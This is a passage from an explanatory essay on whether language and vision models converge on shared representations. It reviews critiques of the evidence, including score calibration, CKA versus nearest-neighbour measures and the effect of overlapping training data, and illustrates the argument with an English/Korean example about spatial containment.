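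The proof also assumes that an observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, but Huh and colleagues accept that this is often untrue. English *in* and Korean *kkita* each leave out some of that information, so the proof does not show that a model trained on English and one trained on Korean would form similar representations of the cassette, the apple and the ring.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For text, that includes people's habits of speech, so this reading is also consistent with models learning an average of how people talk about space.

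### Criticisms of the evidence

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between a vision model and a language model depends on the number of examples. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 0.008 with 15 million pairs to choose from. Two vision models or two language models still agreed fairly well in large collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

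In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match may be a car at the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of examples instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend in agreement when the researchers measured their ability with reasoning tests.

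Larger models may score higher partly by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures rise with the length of the activations, even for unrelated data. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers from which to choose the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings of images and captions and calculated

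calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

where τ is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. A negative result counts as 0. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.07.

Linear CKA compares the overall layouts of two models' activations. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the overall layouts converge remains an open question.

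Some of the similarity may not come from training. In Usama and Chang's study, pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we cannot assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore.

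### Why agreement cannot rule out shared data

Many large language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such overlap in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of models on partly overlapping data sets. Some pairs were image classifiers, and others were small language models trained on texts such as Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly all cases, more overlap went with more similar representations. Giving the models more similar tasks also made their representations more similar, as Huh and colleagues would expect, and the effect was strongest when data overlap and task overlap increased together.

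Similar training data can make two models converge even if neither has learned spatial primitives. Suppose the models average over different web pages, but the text is 90% English and 10% Korean for both. As in the earlier calculation, both models give the cassette and the apple a similarity of 0.9, and the cassette and the ring 0.1. The apple and the ring don't share a word in either language, so their similarity is 0. In both models, the cassette's nearest neighbour is the apple, and the nearest neighbour of the apple and of the ring is the cassette. With one neighbour counted for each scene, the models' mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1, the maximum, although neither has a component for containment.

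A model that averages over text that is 90% Korean would put the cassette closest to the ring instead. Its score with either of the other models would be 2/3, because they would still agree about the neighbours of the apple and the ring. Even this disagreement would be easy to miss in a large test where English and Korean speakers group most scenes alike.

Comparing language models with vision models avoids some of the problem, since photographs are not in English. But people photograph the same kinds of kitchens they write about, and Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data would produce agreement on broad categories anyway. The distinction between tight and loose fit is finer, and their results suggest vision and language models agree less about such details.

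A better comparison would train one model on Korean and another on English, with no translated text in either training set, and test both on scenes that the two languages group differently. If both models had the same components for containment and fit, that would be strong evidence against a language average, though not against inherited structure.
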